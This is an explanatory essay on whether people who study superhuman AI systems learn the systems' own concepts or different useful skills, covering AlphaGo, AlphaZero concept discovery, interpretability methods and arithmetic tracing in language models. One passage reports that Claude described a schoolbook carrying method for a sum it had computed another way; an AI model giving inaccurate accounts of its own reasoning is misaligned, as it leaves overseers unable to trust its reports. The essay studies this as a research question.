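# What people can learn from superhuman AI systems: the system's own knowledge, or useful skills that differ from it

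## What can a machine know that people do not?

Researchers call an AI system superhuman at a task when it outperforms the best human experts. Chess programs reached that level in the 1990s and Go programs in 2016, and players have studied both to improve their own game. A player who improves this way may have learned an idea that the system itself uses, or may have worked out a different but useful idea prompted by the system's moves. The two look much alike to an observer, and a single move in a game of Go shows why.

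### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's, a move called a shoulder hit. Go players traditionally play on the third line for territory and on the fourth for influence over the rest of the board, so pressing down from the fifth seemed to give Lee too much territory. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

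Google reported after the match that, on AlphaGo's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing that move. AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* explains that a "policy network" selects moves and a "value network" predicts the winner; the system first learned from thousands of expert human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome so low a probability of human play. AlphaGo based that estimate partly on the value network and partly on quick simulated games played to the end.

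The 1 in 10,000 odds of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 measure how surprising the move was. Surprise is a poor guide to what only a machine can know, because Google gave the same odds for Lee Sedol's own move 78, which helped him win the fourth game.

Suppose a Go player studies move 37 for a week and plays better afterwards. She may have learned only the move itself, which would be worth little because the position is unlikely to come up again. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) observes that the shoulder hit made sense of two odd earlier moves, 15 and 29, so much of its merit came from stones already on the board. She may have learned a rule of thumb, that a shoulder hit on the fifth line is sometimes worth its drawbacks. Or she may have become less constrained in her play generally. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes the world champion Zhou Ruiyang as saying that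 AlphaGo made players feel freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". Or she may have understood the consideration that made AlphaGo's networks rate the move so highly. Any of these except memorizing the move could plausibly win her more games, but only the last would be knowledge that AlphaGo had.

KataGo, a later program, analyses the game in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) and chooses the same move as AlphaGo, though it would have made one other exchange first. This suggests that the move's merit lies in the position and that anyone who analyses it deeply enough can find the move. We cannot tell from this whether the two programs chose it for the same reasons. AlphaGo's builders could not simply report its reasons either. One of them, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, said that the team made the data sets and the training algorithms, and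 that the moves were "out of our hands".

### Activations, concepts and ratings

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights adjusted during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examines a network from AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. A chess position enters this network as 7,616 numbers, and at layer 19, in the paper's numbering, it is represented by 16,384 unlabelled activations.

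An *encoded concept* is a piece of information that a system represents internally and uses to do its task, such as playing a game. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". They call it knowledge because it helps to solve some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who understands what a beak is can pick out the beaks of birds they have never seen.

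To find encoded concepts, researchers usually look for directions. If the activations at a layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, then a direction in that space is another list of numbers of the same length. Lecture slides from Brown University give the standard example from language: take the activations for "King", subtract those for "Man", and what remains points roughly towards royalty. A direction that researchers take to stand for an encoded concept is a *concept vector*. To measure how strongly an input displays the concept, they multiply the vector and the activations entry by entry and add up the results:

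score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

where v is the concept vector and z the activations. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes how this works with images. People collect pictures of striped things, the network processes them, and the resulting activations yield a direction for "striped". Researchers can then test whether the network's verdict of "zebra" is sensitive to that direction.

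The vector is still the researchers' tool, and it can mislead them. The method assumes that networks store concepts along straight lines. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though they cite a good deal of evidence for it, and they accept that they may overlook concepts stored in other ways. It can also be unclear what a direction represents. People chose the pictures used to find the direction for stripes, so they have a fair idea what it represents. When an algorithm finds a direction without human labels, somebody still has to work out what it represents, if it represents anything a person could name.

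Playing strength is far easier to measure. The Elo rating, which chess and Go both use, turns a history of results into a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 0.5 chance of winning. A forum post on the *11th Chunlan Cup* (2016), a Go tournament, gives a player rated 3,492 a 0.8876 chance against an opponent rated 3,133, and a player rated 3,434 a 0.6985 chance against an opponent rated 3,288. People and programs can be rated on the same scale, which lets us say with some confidence that a program is superhuman. But a rating is calculated only from results. A player who gains 100 points can expect to score about 0.64 against her former self,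 but her rating doesn't show whether she improved by learning a machine's concept, by developing her own, or for an unrelated reason such as better sleep.

### Three sources of superhuman performance

Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of the machine's advantage: sheer computational power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people lack.

Their programmers gave early chess engines human chess knowledge, and the engines beat humans by examining orders of magnitude more variations than any player could. People cannot learn this ability from the engines because it depends on the hardware. A grandmaster may understand how an engine searches and still be unable to check millions of positions before her clock runs out.

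People can learn what a computation finds without repeating the computation. Suppose a chess engine searches a billion positions and finds a sacrifice that wins by force. The winning line may be only eight moves long, so a person can memorise it, check it, see why it works and recognise a similar chance in a later game. She would then have an idea that the engine may never have encoded, since it needed only a very large number of positions and a score for each.

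The other two sources, new reasoning over old material and wholly new knowledge, don't have this hardware limit, and Schut and colleagues call both "superhuman knowledge". A Go opening shows what the first might look like. Players had long known how to invade a corner at the point three lines in from each edge, but thought it a bad idea early in the game because the textbook sequence gave the opponent too much influence. Baker and Fan explain that AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, which kept the territory and gave away less influence. This was a new use of familiar moves. It is harder to find an example of wholly new knowledge, partly because any description of it would have to use existing words.

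In practice the three sources overlap, as move 37 shows. The forum exchange *what was so great about move 37* discusses whether AlphaGo's extensive search makes the move less creative; one answer is that search made the move more probable, "which is why it found it". Bailey's account also partly credits the value network's judgement. Training makes the sources even harder to separate. AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. The network could therefore come to encode a strategy that was first found through computation, which would make that strategy a candidate for teaching.

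### The diagram of M and H

Been Kim, an AI researcher, gave a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. Its abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, sets the goal of a language "that will enable us to learn from and be inspired by AI". Kim depicted what humans have representations of and what machines have representations of as two overlapping regions. According to AIhub, AlphaGo's move 37 lay in the machine-only part, and the new language would be meant to enlarge the overlap.

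Schut, Kim and their co-authors adopted this picture and labelled machine knowledge M and human knowledge H. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know; H−M is what only people know; and M−H is *machine-unique knowledge*, what only the machine knows. They hypothesize that M−H is not empty and that people can learn some of it. In *Position*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from a similar premise, that humans and machines have different concepts, and conclude that people will need new words for the machine's concepts.

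The picture is helpful, but it is not obvious what the circles contain. AIhub reports both that move 37 sits in the machine-only region and that it "expanded the knowledge of Go players". If the item is the move itself, it left the machine-only region as soon as the game was broadcast. If the item is AlphaGo's internal grounds for the move, it may still be there, and the players gained something else.

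*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the AlphaZero study, states that a representational space "forms the basis of and gives rise to knowledge and abilities", and so uses "representational space and knowledge interchangeably". This shorthand is convenient, but it assumes an answer to whether a chess player who starts finding AlphaZero's moves has also taken on its representation. That needs investigating, because different representations can give rise to the same ability. For example, two people may both work out that 98 times 102 is 9,996, one by long multiplication and the other by noticing that it is 100 squared minus 2 squared. They do equally well on this sum, but the second person will find it easier to work out 997 times 1,003 in their head.

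The 2025 journal version drops that sentence. H now stands for "the human's vocabulary—concepts, knowledge, and the capabilities they enable", and M for the machine's equivalent. This is better because it distinguishes concepts from the capabilities they enable, which leaves open that a different concept could have enabled the same capability. Part of the problem remains, because all three still belong to one set. A player who gains a capability therefore enlarges H, whatever lies behind the gain, and Schut and colleagues still write later in the paper of expanding "the human representational space (H)".

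They could reply that a learner who solves new problems of the right kind has learned a concept, since they define a concept as something one can pass to another agent to help it solve a task. That is a reasonable way to use the word. But their method also identifies each of AlphaZero's concepts with a particular vector in its network, and a learner's success on new problems does not by itself show that she has learned the same concept the vector represents.

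### Two things a learner might gain

*Concept acquisition* occurs when a person comes to hold the concept that the system encodes. On the diagram, the concept moves from M−H into the overlap. *Learning from interaction* is a broader term for any lasting gain in skill or understanding from contact with a system, whether or not it matches the system's internals. It includes concept acquisition through such contact, but also cases like that of a player who studies move 37 and forms a sound idea about the fifth line that no part of AlphaGo ever represented. Her idea adds to H−M and leaves the overlap unchanged.

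People can profit from a machine without learning anything from it. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) had 177 participants look for the most rewarding eight-move path through small networks of six points. Participants played in chains of eight, and each watched the previous player's path on the same network before choosing their own. In half of the chains, an algorithm took the second place. People usually avoid a large early loss even when it leads to a bigger gain later, and the algorithm had the opposite bias. The person directly after the algorithm did better, but the benefit soon disappeared down the chain, because people copied paths less faithfully when those paths went against their own bias. Nobody told participants whether the previous player was a human or a program. Each person played a given network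 only once, so the person after the algorithm could have gained by copying its path without becoming more willing to accept early losses.

Learning facts *about* a system is another kind of learning. AIhub describes work in which Kim's team and a world chess champion charted when and where AlphaZero's network comes to represent human chess ideas, such as putting the opponent in check. A researcher could memorize that chart and play no better, while a Go professional can learn a great deal from AlphaGo's games without knowing that it has two networks.

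People who improve by studying a superhuman system may be learning the system's own concepts or useful skills that differ from them. We can't tell which from ratings and test scores alone, because either would raise them. The question remains open even in the most direct attempt so far, in which Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four chess grandmasters.

Whether people learn the system's own knowledge or a useful skill that differs from it matters more for some purposes than for others. The 2023 preprint describes a hypothetical system that diagnoses cancer more accurately than any doctor, and raises the hope that doctors who learned its rationale could use it to make new breakthroughs. A doctor who misunderstood the system but learned a better way to read scans would still be a better doctor. In AI safety, the purpose is often to supervise the system itself. The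 talk *Alignment and Interpretability* argues that people need to expand what they know so that they can communicate with machines, align values with them and prepare for unexpected harms. A supervisor has to anticipate what this particular system will do, including in untested situations, and it is much less clear that a good idea of her own would help her do that.

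## How can one tell whether a learner has the machine's concept or a different skill?

Arithmetic shows more clearly than chess or Go that different methods can produce the same results, because everyone knows the right answers and researchers have partly traced how an AI system reaches them.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It learns to do arithmetic during training, without anyone programming it to. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers followed the calculation inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

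The network runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer at about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using what is in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later parts of the network combine the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

A child using the schoolbook method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5. She gets 95 too, so a teacher who marked only the answers could not tell her method from Claude's. Asking Claude doesn't help either, because when the researchers asked how it had found 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums directly and developed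 its own method.

Anthropic says its tracing technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. The evidence for the last-digit step is better because the researchers changed that step and saw the effect. The component for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model predicts the publication year of a journal volume. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

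Researchers have since studied addition in other models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) covers four openly available ones, all of which get at least 98.5% of simple additions right, and reports separate internal pathways for different digit positions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though its activations for the twelve months lie in a circle, like the hours on a clock, which would suggest that it moves six places round.

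To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems. In over 60% of cases the model then produced the sum they had predicted, such as 14 (or sometimes, oddly, 114), and it never produced a month. In 63% of the questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but failed to turn it into the right month, so a wrong answer can come from a mostly sound method.

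Even two machines trained on the same task may use different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that one form of addition can be done with several strategies, and that the representations a network learns depend randomly on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts its weights in training.

None of this settles exactly what Claude does. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) regards the 2025 tracing results as suggestive but not definitive evidence about the algorithms language models use. Dalton also distinguishes silent arithmetic from written working. In the final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, writing out the steps raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, and the written steps that used carried digits had an unusually strong influence on what followed. So a model that writes down a carried 1 on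 the way to its answer may really be using it, whereas Claude gave its account after answering.

### What eight labels leave open

If methods are hard to trace, perhaps a learner could identify a system's concept by collecting enough of its answers. Suppose a chess program labels positions by whether a pawn sacrifice is worth making, and only four yes/no features matter: whether the opponent's king is exposed, whether the player is ahead in development (has more pieces in play), whether pawns block the centre, and whether the queens are still on the board.

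Four yes/no features give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of position. If a concept is any assignment of yes or no to each kind, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. Suppose the program labels eight kinds for a learner. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, leaving 2⁸ = 256, one for each way of labeling the other eight kinds. For any unseen kind, 128 of these concepts give yes and 128 give no, so counting the concepts that fit gives the learner no reason to prefer either answer. Even after 15 labels, two concepts remain, and they give opposite answers for the last kind.

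Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about addition in 1982, in his interpretation of Wittgenstein, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, her correct answers so far fit both "plus" and "quus", an invented operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone using quus would have given the same answers so far, but would answer 5 to 68 + 57 instead of 125.

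People often learn from a handful of examples because they don't treat every possible concept as equally likely. Suppose the chess learner and her teacher both assume that the verdict depends only on whether one feature is present. Then only eight concepts are possible, and three well-chosen labels are enough to identify the right one. Learning theorists call such assumptions inductive biases, and teaching is quick when the teacher and learner share them.

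When they don't, it can fail without anybody noticing. Suppose the program recommends the sacrifice only if the king is exposed *and* the player is ahead in development. The eight kinds of position it labels happen to be those in which both conditions hold or neither does. A learner who expects a single feature concludes that she should sacrifice whenever the king is exposed, and this fits all eight labels. The program never recommends the sacrifice in the other eight kinds, but her rule recommends it in four of them. Her rule could even be better than the program's, because if the sacrifice works exactly when the king is exposed, hers is right about all 16 kinds and the program's about only 12.

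The evidence on how far people and machines share biases is mixed, and the question remains open. Claude has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people have, and Llama gets from August to February by a route that a person might take. But in the path-finding experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, people tended to avoid early losses and the algorithm tended to do the opposite. People and models can also differ in how well they extend addition to longer numbers. People who have learned column addition can use it on numbers of any length, given enough paper. Barman and colleagues found that models were close to perfect on sums of the lengths they had met in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Of six remedies from earlier research, many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse.

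Kripke's answer to the puzzle was that "plus" means addition because a community of speakers corrects people who use it otherwise. As Barman and colleagues point out, this determines which response counts as correct but leaves open what capacity produces it. Kripke's answer helps even less with a concept that only a machine has, because no community uses the concept and the system itself is the only standard for judging a new case.

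### Prediction, task gain and internal match

This makes it natural to test a learner against the system's own labels. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, describe such a test as part of a wider proposal for models that teach people through conversation. Let x be an input to the system and y its output. A concept function f assigns a label to them:

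c = f(x, y)

The learner sees a new x, and perhaps y, and gives her own label ĉ. Her score is the share of new cases on which ĉ equals c. In chess, x could be a position and c a yes-or-no label for whether a certain concept applies to it. If researchers have found a concept vector, they can define f to output yes whenever the position's score on that vector passes a threshold. Any doubt about whether the vector represents something the network uses then applies to the test too.

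Researchers call a person's ability to predict a system in this way simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In forward simulation, the person predicts the system's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, she sees the system's answer to one input and predicts its answer to an altered version. Counterfactual simulation is usually more informative here, because an examiner can choose alterations for which rival concepts lead to different predictions.

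Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test of this kind with 50 yes/no questions and seven altered versions of each. One question is whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and a variant changes the car to a sports car. Participants saw the model's answer to the original and predicted its answer to the variant, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models given the same task. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve.

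Earlier research had given reason to doubt that such explanations describe how a model really reaches its answers, but they can evidently still be useful. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as a measure of an explanation's usefulness, not of its faithfulness to what happens inside the model. In the extreme case of Claude's sum, anyone who believes its story about carrying the 1 will correctly predict that it answers 95 but be wrong about the method. A good score therefore shows that the learner's labels match the system's on the cases tested. It is weak evidence about how she arrives at them, or about whether they would match on cases unlike those in the test.

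Gain on the task is easier to measure because it doesn't require access to f. Kim and colleagues recommend it as the fallback when researchers cannot obtain the system's label, and give a chess player's Elo rating as an example. Gain is also what a player or a doctor usually cares about. Comparing it with the gain of a group that practises for the same time without the system can show that contact with the system caused the improvement. But the chess learner with the wrong rule about exposed kings would score full marks on this measure. A learner who has the concept can also fail, for instance if she recognises the right positions but lacks the technique to win them.

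The most direct approach would be to compare what happens inside the system with what happens inside the learner, but even the machine's half is difficult. Dalton could read from Olmo's activations whether a sum involved a carried digit, but could not reliably control the answer by changing that information. One method learns which part of the activations to swap between two sums. On 64 test pairs, it produced the complete answer expected from the changed carry 1.6% of the time early in Olmo's training and 12.5% of the time in the finished model. Copying whole activations at selected places never worked. Perhaps the model uses the carry in a more scattered form, or perhaps the swaps were in the wrong places. A network may not use all the information that researchers can read in it, and only information it uses would count as an encoded concept.

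Someone who pictures the year as a circle and counts round it to February would match Llama's circular representation of the months but use a different method from the model's.

Nobody can inspect a chess player's neurons in as much detail as an AI system's internals, so her mistakes are better evidence of the method she uses. In addition problems, for example, someone who forgets to carry will answer 85 to 36 + 59 but will get 32 + 45 right, because that sum has nothing to carry. Someone who combines a correct last digit with a poor estimate can be out by ten on either sum. An examiner could learn little from one mistake but could distinguish the methods quite well from a few dozen. This works only if the examiner already has candidate methods in mind, and these are harder to think of when the method belongs to a superhuman system.

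A learner's own account is poor evidence of which one they have learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain those judgements using general beliefs about how people decide. Language models have a similar problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that a model can put a small set of its representations into words, while much more processing happens automatically. Claude's mental arithmetic may be part of that automatic processing, though the study does not base this distinction on addition.

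Researchers can make a model's self-reports more trustworthy by intervening on the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they inject a concept into a model's activations to test whether its report depends on the state it describes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives reason for scepticism, because in the experiments it examines, a simple classifier that sees only the model's input does as well as the model.

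### Prediction against performance

Because we cannot inspect the learner, we have to rely mostly on prediction and task gain, which are more useful together than separately.

| | Performs better | Does not perform better |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the system | Probably the system's concept, especially if she also foresees its mistakes | Knowledge about the system, or a concept she cannot yet put to use |
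| Does not predict the system | A different skill, from the system or from elsewhere | No learning that these tests can detect |

The clearest case of a different skill is a learner who improves but can't predict what the system will do, like the player with the rule about exposed kings. A control group would show whether the system contributed to her progress.

A learner who gets better at predicting a system's answers but not at the task itself may have learned only the system's habits. A researcher may know, for example, that Llama tends to go wrong when a count of months runs past December, and use this to predict its errors without getting any better at counting months. But a player who has learned a concept and plays too slowly to apply it in a game could show the same result. More thinking time would help to separate the two cases. If neither prediction nor performance improves, the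 learner may still have gained something that takes longer to show or that the test questions missed.

The top left cell is the one that people tend to read too much into. A superhuman system is usually right, so anybody who gets better at its task will agree with it more often. Suppose the system is right on 95% of a set of yes/no questions, and a learner improves from 70% to 80% by a method of her own, with mistakes unrelated to the system's. Two parties agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong, so her agreement with the system goes from

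0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

to

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77.

The learner agrees with the system on nine more questions in every hundred, but has learned nothing about how it works. The problem is worse if the examiner treats the system's answers as correct, as can happen in chess when a strong program marks the test, because the same score then measures both agreement with the system and improvement.

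A better test would ask the learner, for every question, both what she thinks is right and what she thinks the system will answer. Hong and Roth did part of this by telling participants to predict the model and leave aside their own view. If a learner understands the system, her two answers should differ where the system is wrong. Such errors are hard to find in a superhuman system. In chess, a stronger program or a much longer search can expose them, but in other fields there may be nobody who can identify them.

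### Skill and shared concepts

If a learner passes all of these tests, whether she has the system's concept or just a very similar ability depends partly on how skill is related to knowledge. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true, and does not reduce to it. If every intelligent act required first consulting a fact, then consulting that fact, which one can also do well or badly, would require consulting another, and nobody would ever begin. Language seems to support Ryle's view, since native speakers produce fluent sentences but, as Kim and colleagues observe, struggle to teach anyone the rules.

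In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue, against Ryle, that know-how is knowledge of a fact. On their account, to know how to swim is to know, of some particular way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. They answer Ryle's regress argument by denying that people must consult a fact before acting on it. They also point out that someone can know how to do a thing without being able to do it, as a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she cannot do herself. One objection is that someone can read about a way of swimming, believe the description, and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that a swimmer grasps the fact in a practical way, but that sounds rather like having the ability, which is what Ryle said know-how was.

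Their account easily accommodates the difference between acquiring a machine's concept and learning another skill. The two people who worked out 98 times 102 differently both know how to multiply, but their knowledge is about different ways of multiplying. On Ryle's account, skill consists in what a person would do across a wide range of circumstances, so the two multipliers differ in skill only to the extent that they would sometimes perform differently. The two accounts differ less than it may seem, because different methods usually lead to different performances in some circumstances.

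Philosophers also disagree about whether two minds can share a concept that they represent differently. Those who think they can start from ordinary communication. Jerry Fodor insisted in *Concepts* (1998) that many people can have the same concept, and objected to theories on which differences in their other beliefs would prevent this. The vision scientist David Marr, in a framework that Kim and colleagues mention, distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the machinery that carries out the procedure. Someone who learned addition on an abacus and someone who learned it on paper follow different procedures to compute the same sums, and it would be strange to conclude that they have different concepts of addition.

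On a rival view, a concept is defined partly by the inferences a person draws with it. W. V. Quine's example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys shows why this view is appealing. As far as anyone knows, these are the same creatures, yet having a heart is a different idea from having kidneys. By the same reasoning, a player and a program have different concepts if they recommend the same sacrifices, but one does so because the king is exposed and the other because of something correlated with that. It is hard to decide how many of the inferences have to match, and if all of them do, hardly any two people share a concept.

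Requiring a learner's representations to match the machine's seems too strict, since even two networks that learned the same sums with different optimizers could fail that test. Testing only for agreement on ordinary cases is too lenient, because different concepts can give the same answers there. Someone who sorts animals by whether they have a heart and someone who sorts them by whether they have kidneys will agree about ordinary animals, but disagree about one whose kidneys a vet has removed. An examiner has to find a case where the candidate concepts give different answers, and it may be very hard to know where to look when only a machine has the concept.

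## Did chess grandmasters learn AlphaZero's concepts?

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best chess players. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards. Whether this shows that they learned its concepts depends on how the researchers identified those concepts and what the players' scores measured.

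### Human ideas in a self-taught network

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it did not have to represent the game as people do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the source of the chart mentioned earlier, used linear probes to find when and where human chess ideas appear in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, whose weights researchers fit to predict something about the position, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. If a probe does well on new positions, but much worse when it gets only the raw board or the activations of an untrained network, training has made that information easier to read from the layer.

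The probes worked for many human ideas, in many cases starting around step 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero also came to value the pieces roughly as people do. When the researchers predicted its evaluations from piece counts alone, the weights for the pieces settled near the conventional values after about 128,000 steps.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. Probes could detect imbalance, one of the concepts the researchers took from the leading chess engine Stockfish, in AlphaZero's early layers but not in the last layer of its main body, and it had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluations. The later layers were generally harder to interpret, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns that a separate method found there.

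The researchers also trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two training runs gave the first reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave the second nearly as much. Someone who picked up one run's strong preference would therefore have learned something about that run but very little about chess.

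Human concepts are also harder to detect in the deeper layers of a different kind of chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that plays at grandmaster level without any search. Their probes for six strategic ideas were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65% accurate in deep ones, where guessing would score about 50%. They conclude that the deep layers hold "alien" representations. A more ordinary explanation is that these layers select the move, which no longer requires a separate record of things like who controls the centre.

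Probe accuracy also fell when Lomasov and colleagues tested positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. For knight outposts (safe advanced squares for a knight), it dropped from 83.6% to 72.4%. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. It may, but they had fitted these probes to ordinary chess positions, so part of the drop could come from the probes rather than the network.

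### From lines of play to a vector

Probes like these start from a human definition, so they can only detect ideas that people already have. Schut and colleagues started instead from AlphaZero's choices.

Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network's evaluations of moves and positions with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play for both sides, along with many lines that it explored and rated lower.

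Schut and colleagues assume that there is a reason for the preference, and that this reason is a concept that shows up more strongly along the chosen line than along an inferior one. (If the point of the plan is to prevent something, the concept should show up less strongly, and they reverse the inequality below.) Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations t moves into the chosen line, and let z⁻ₜ,ⱼ be its activations at the same depth in an inferior line that branches off after j moves. They look for the vector v that minimises

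|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j

where v · z is the concept score from earlier. The quantity they minimise is called the L1 norm of v. Minimising it tends to set most entries to exactly zero, which suits their definition of a concept as a unit with nothing irrelevant in it.

A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the chosen line exceeds the inferior one by 4 on the first and by 1 on the second, and the scores must differ by at least 1, so that 4v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1. Using only the first activation takes a weight of 0.25, and using only the second takes a weight of 1. Any mixture takes a total weight of more than 0.25, so the method puts all the weight on the first activation. Without the minimum difference of 1, a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality with no weight at all. A vector of zeros also satisfies the formula as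 printed, so a working version must rule it out somehow.

One position gives at most a few dozen inequalities, while a vector at layer 19 has 16,384 entries, so many quite different vectors will satisfy them. The sparsest of these vectors may not be the closest to anything AlphaZero uses.

Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a set of strategic puzzles, the vectors they found at layer 19 satisfied the inequalities on 92% of new examples. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations towards these vectors, the network solved more puzzles of the matching type. This is good evidence that the method can find vectors that affect AlphaZero's moves. But because the test used known concepts, it supports the method more than it supports any particular new vector.

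### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

To find difficult positions, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself and kept 3,974 positions in which the final version chose a different move from a version 75 Elo points weaker. These positions yielded many vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

Their first filter was whether another network could learn the concept from examples. They collected *prototypes*, positions that strongly display a given concept, by choosing ones where the vector's score was higher along AlphaZero's chosen line than along an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. It had to be good at chess but unfamiliar with the concept, so they used the latest version that agreed with the final AlphaZero's first choice of move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.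 This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The student then learned to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some prototypes and was tested on others.

Lessons from a much stronger player may help whatever their topic. Schut and colleagues therefore trained other student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with its preferred moves. The students trained on prototypes improved more than these students on new examples of the concept, which suggests that the prototypes share something a network can learn. They also improved more on random positions. So the prototypes were better general lessons in playing like AlphaZero, and the same could be true for people.

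The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own. From each set of activations they derived a list of basis vectors, directions that can be combined to rebuild the activations. A concept passed if the list from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than the list from human games, no matter how many basis vectors the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so the two filters together let through about 17 or 18 of every thousand.

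The novelty filter may let through slightly too many concepts. The concept vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, which probably gave the list from those games an advantage.

### What the rank comparison shows

Schut and colleagues also use these activations to argue that AlphaZero has knowledge that people lack. They compare the ranks of the two sets of activations. A set's rank is the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. For example, points on a flat sheet of paper vary in only two directions, even though the sheet is in a three-dimensional room.

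At layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, which leads to the choice of move, it was 6,544 for the human games and 6,771 for AlphaZero's. For the raw board positions, the rank was slightly higher for the human games, at 730 compared with 728. This makes it less likely that AlphaZero's games just contain more varied positions, though two sets of positions can have the same rank and still differ in how the pieces work together.

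The comparison therefore suggests that AlphaZero's games produce a wider range of internal states in its network than grandmasters' games do. It is much weaker evidence of what grandmasters know, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network. The "human" set is the network's response to positions from human games. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get to use it because her opponents avoid the positions where it works.

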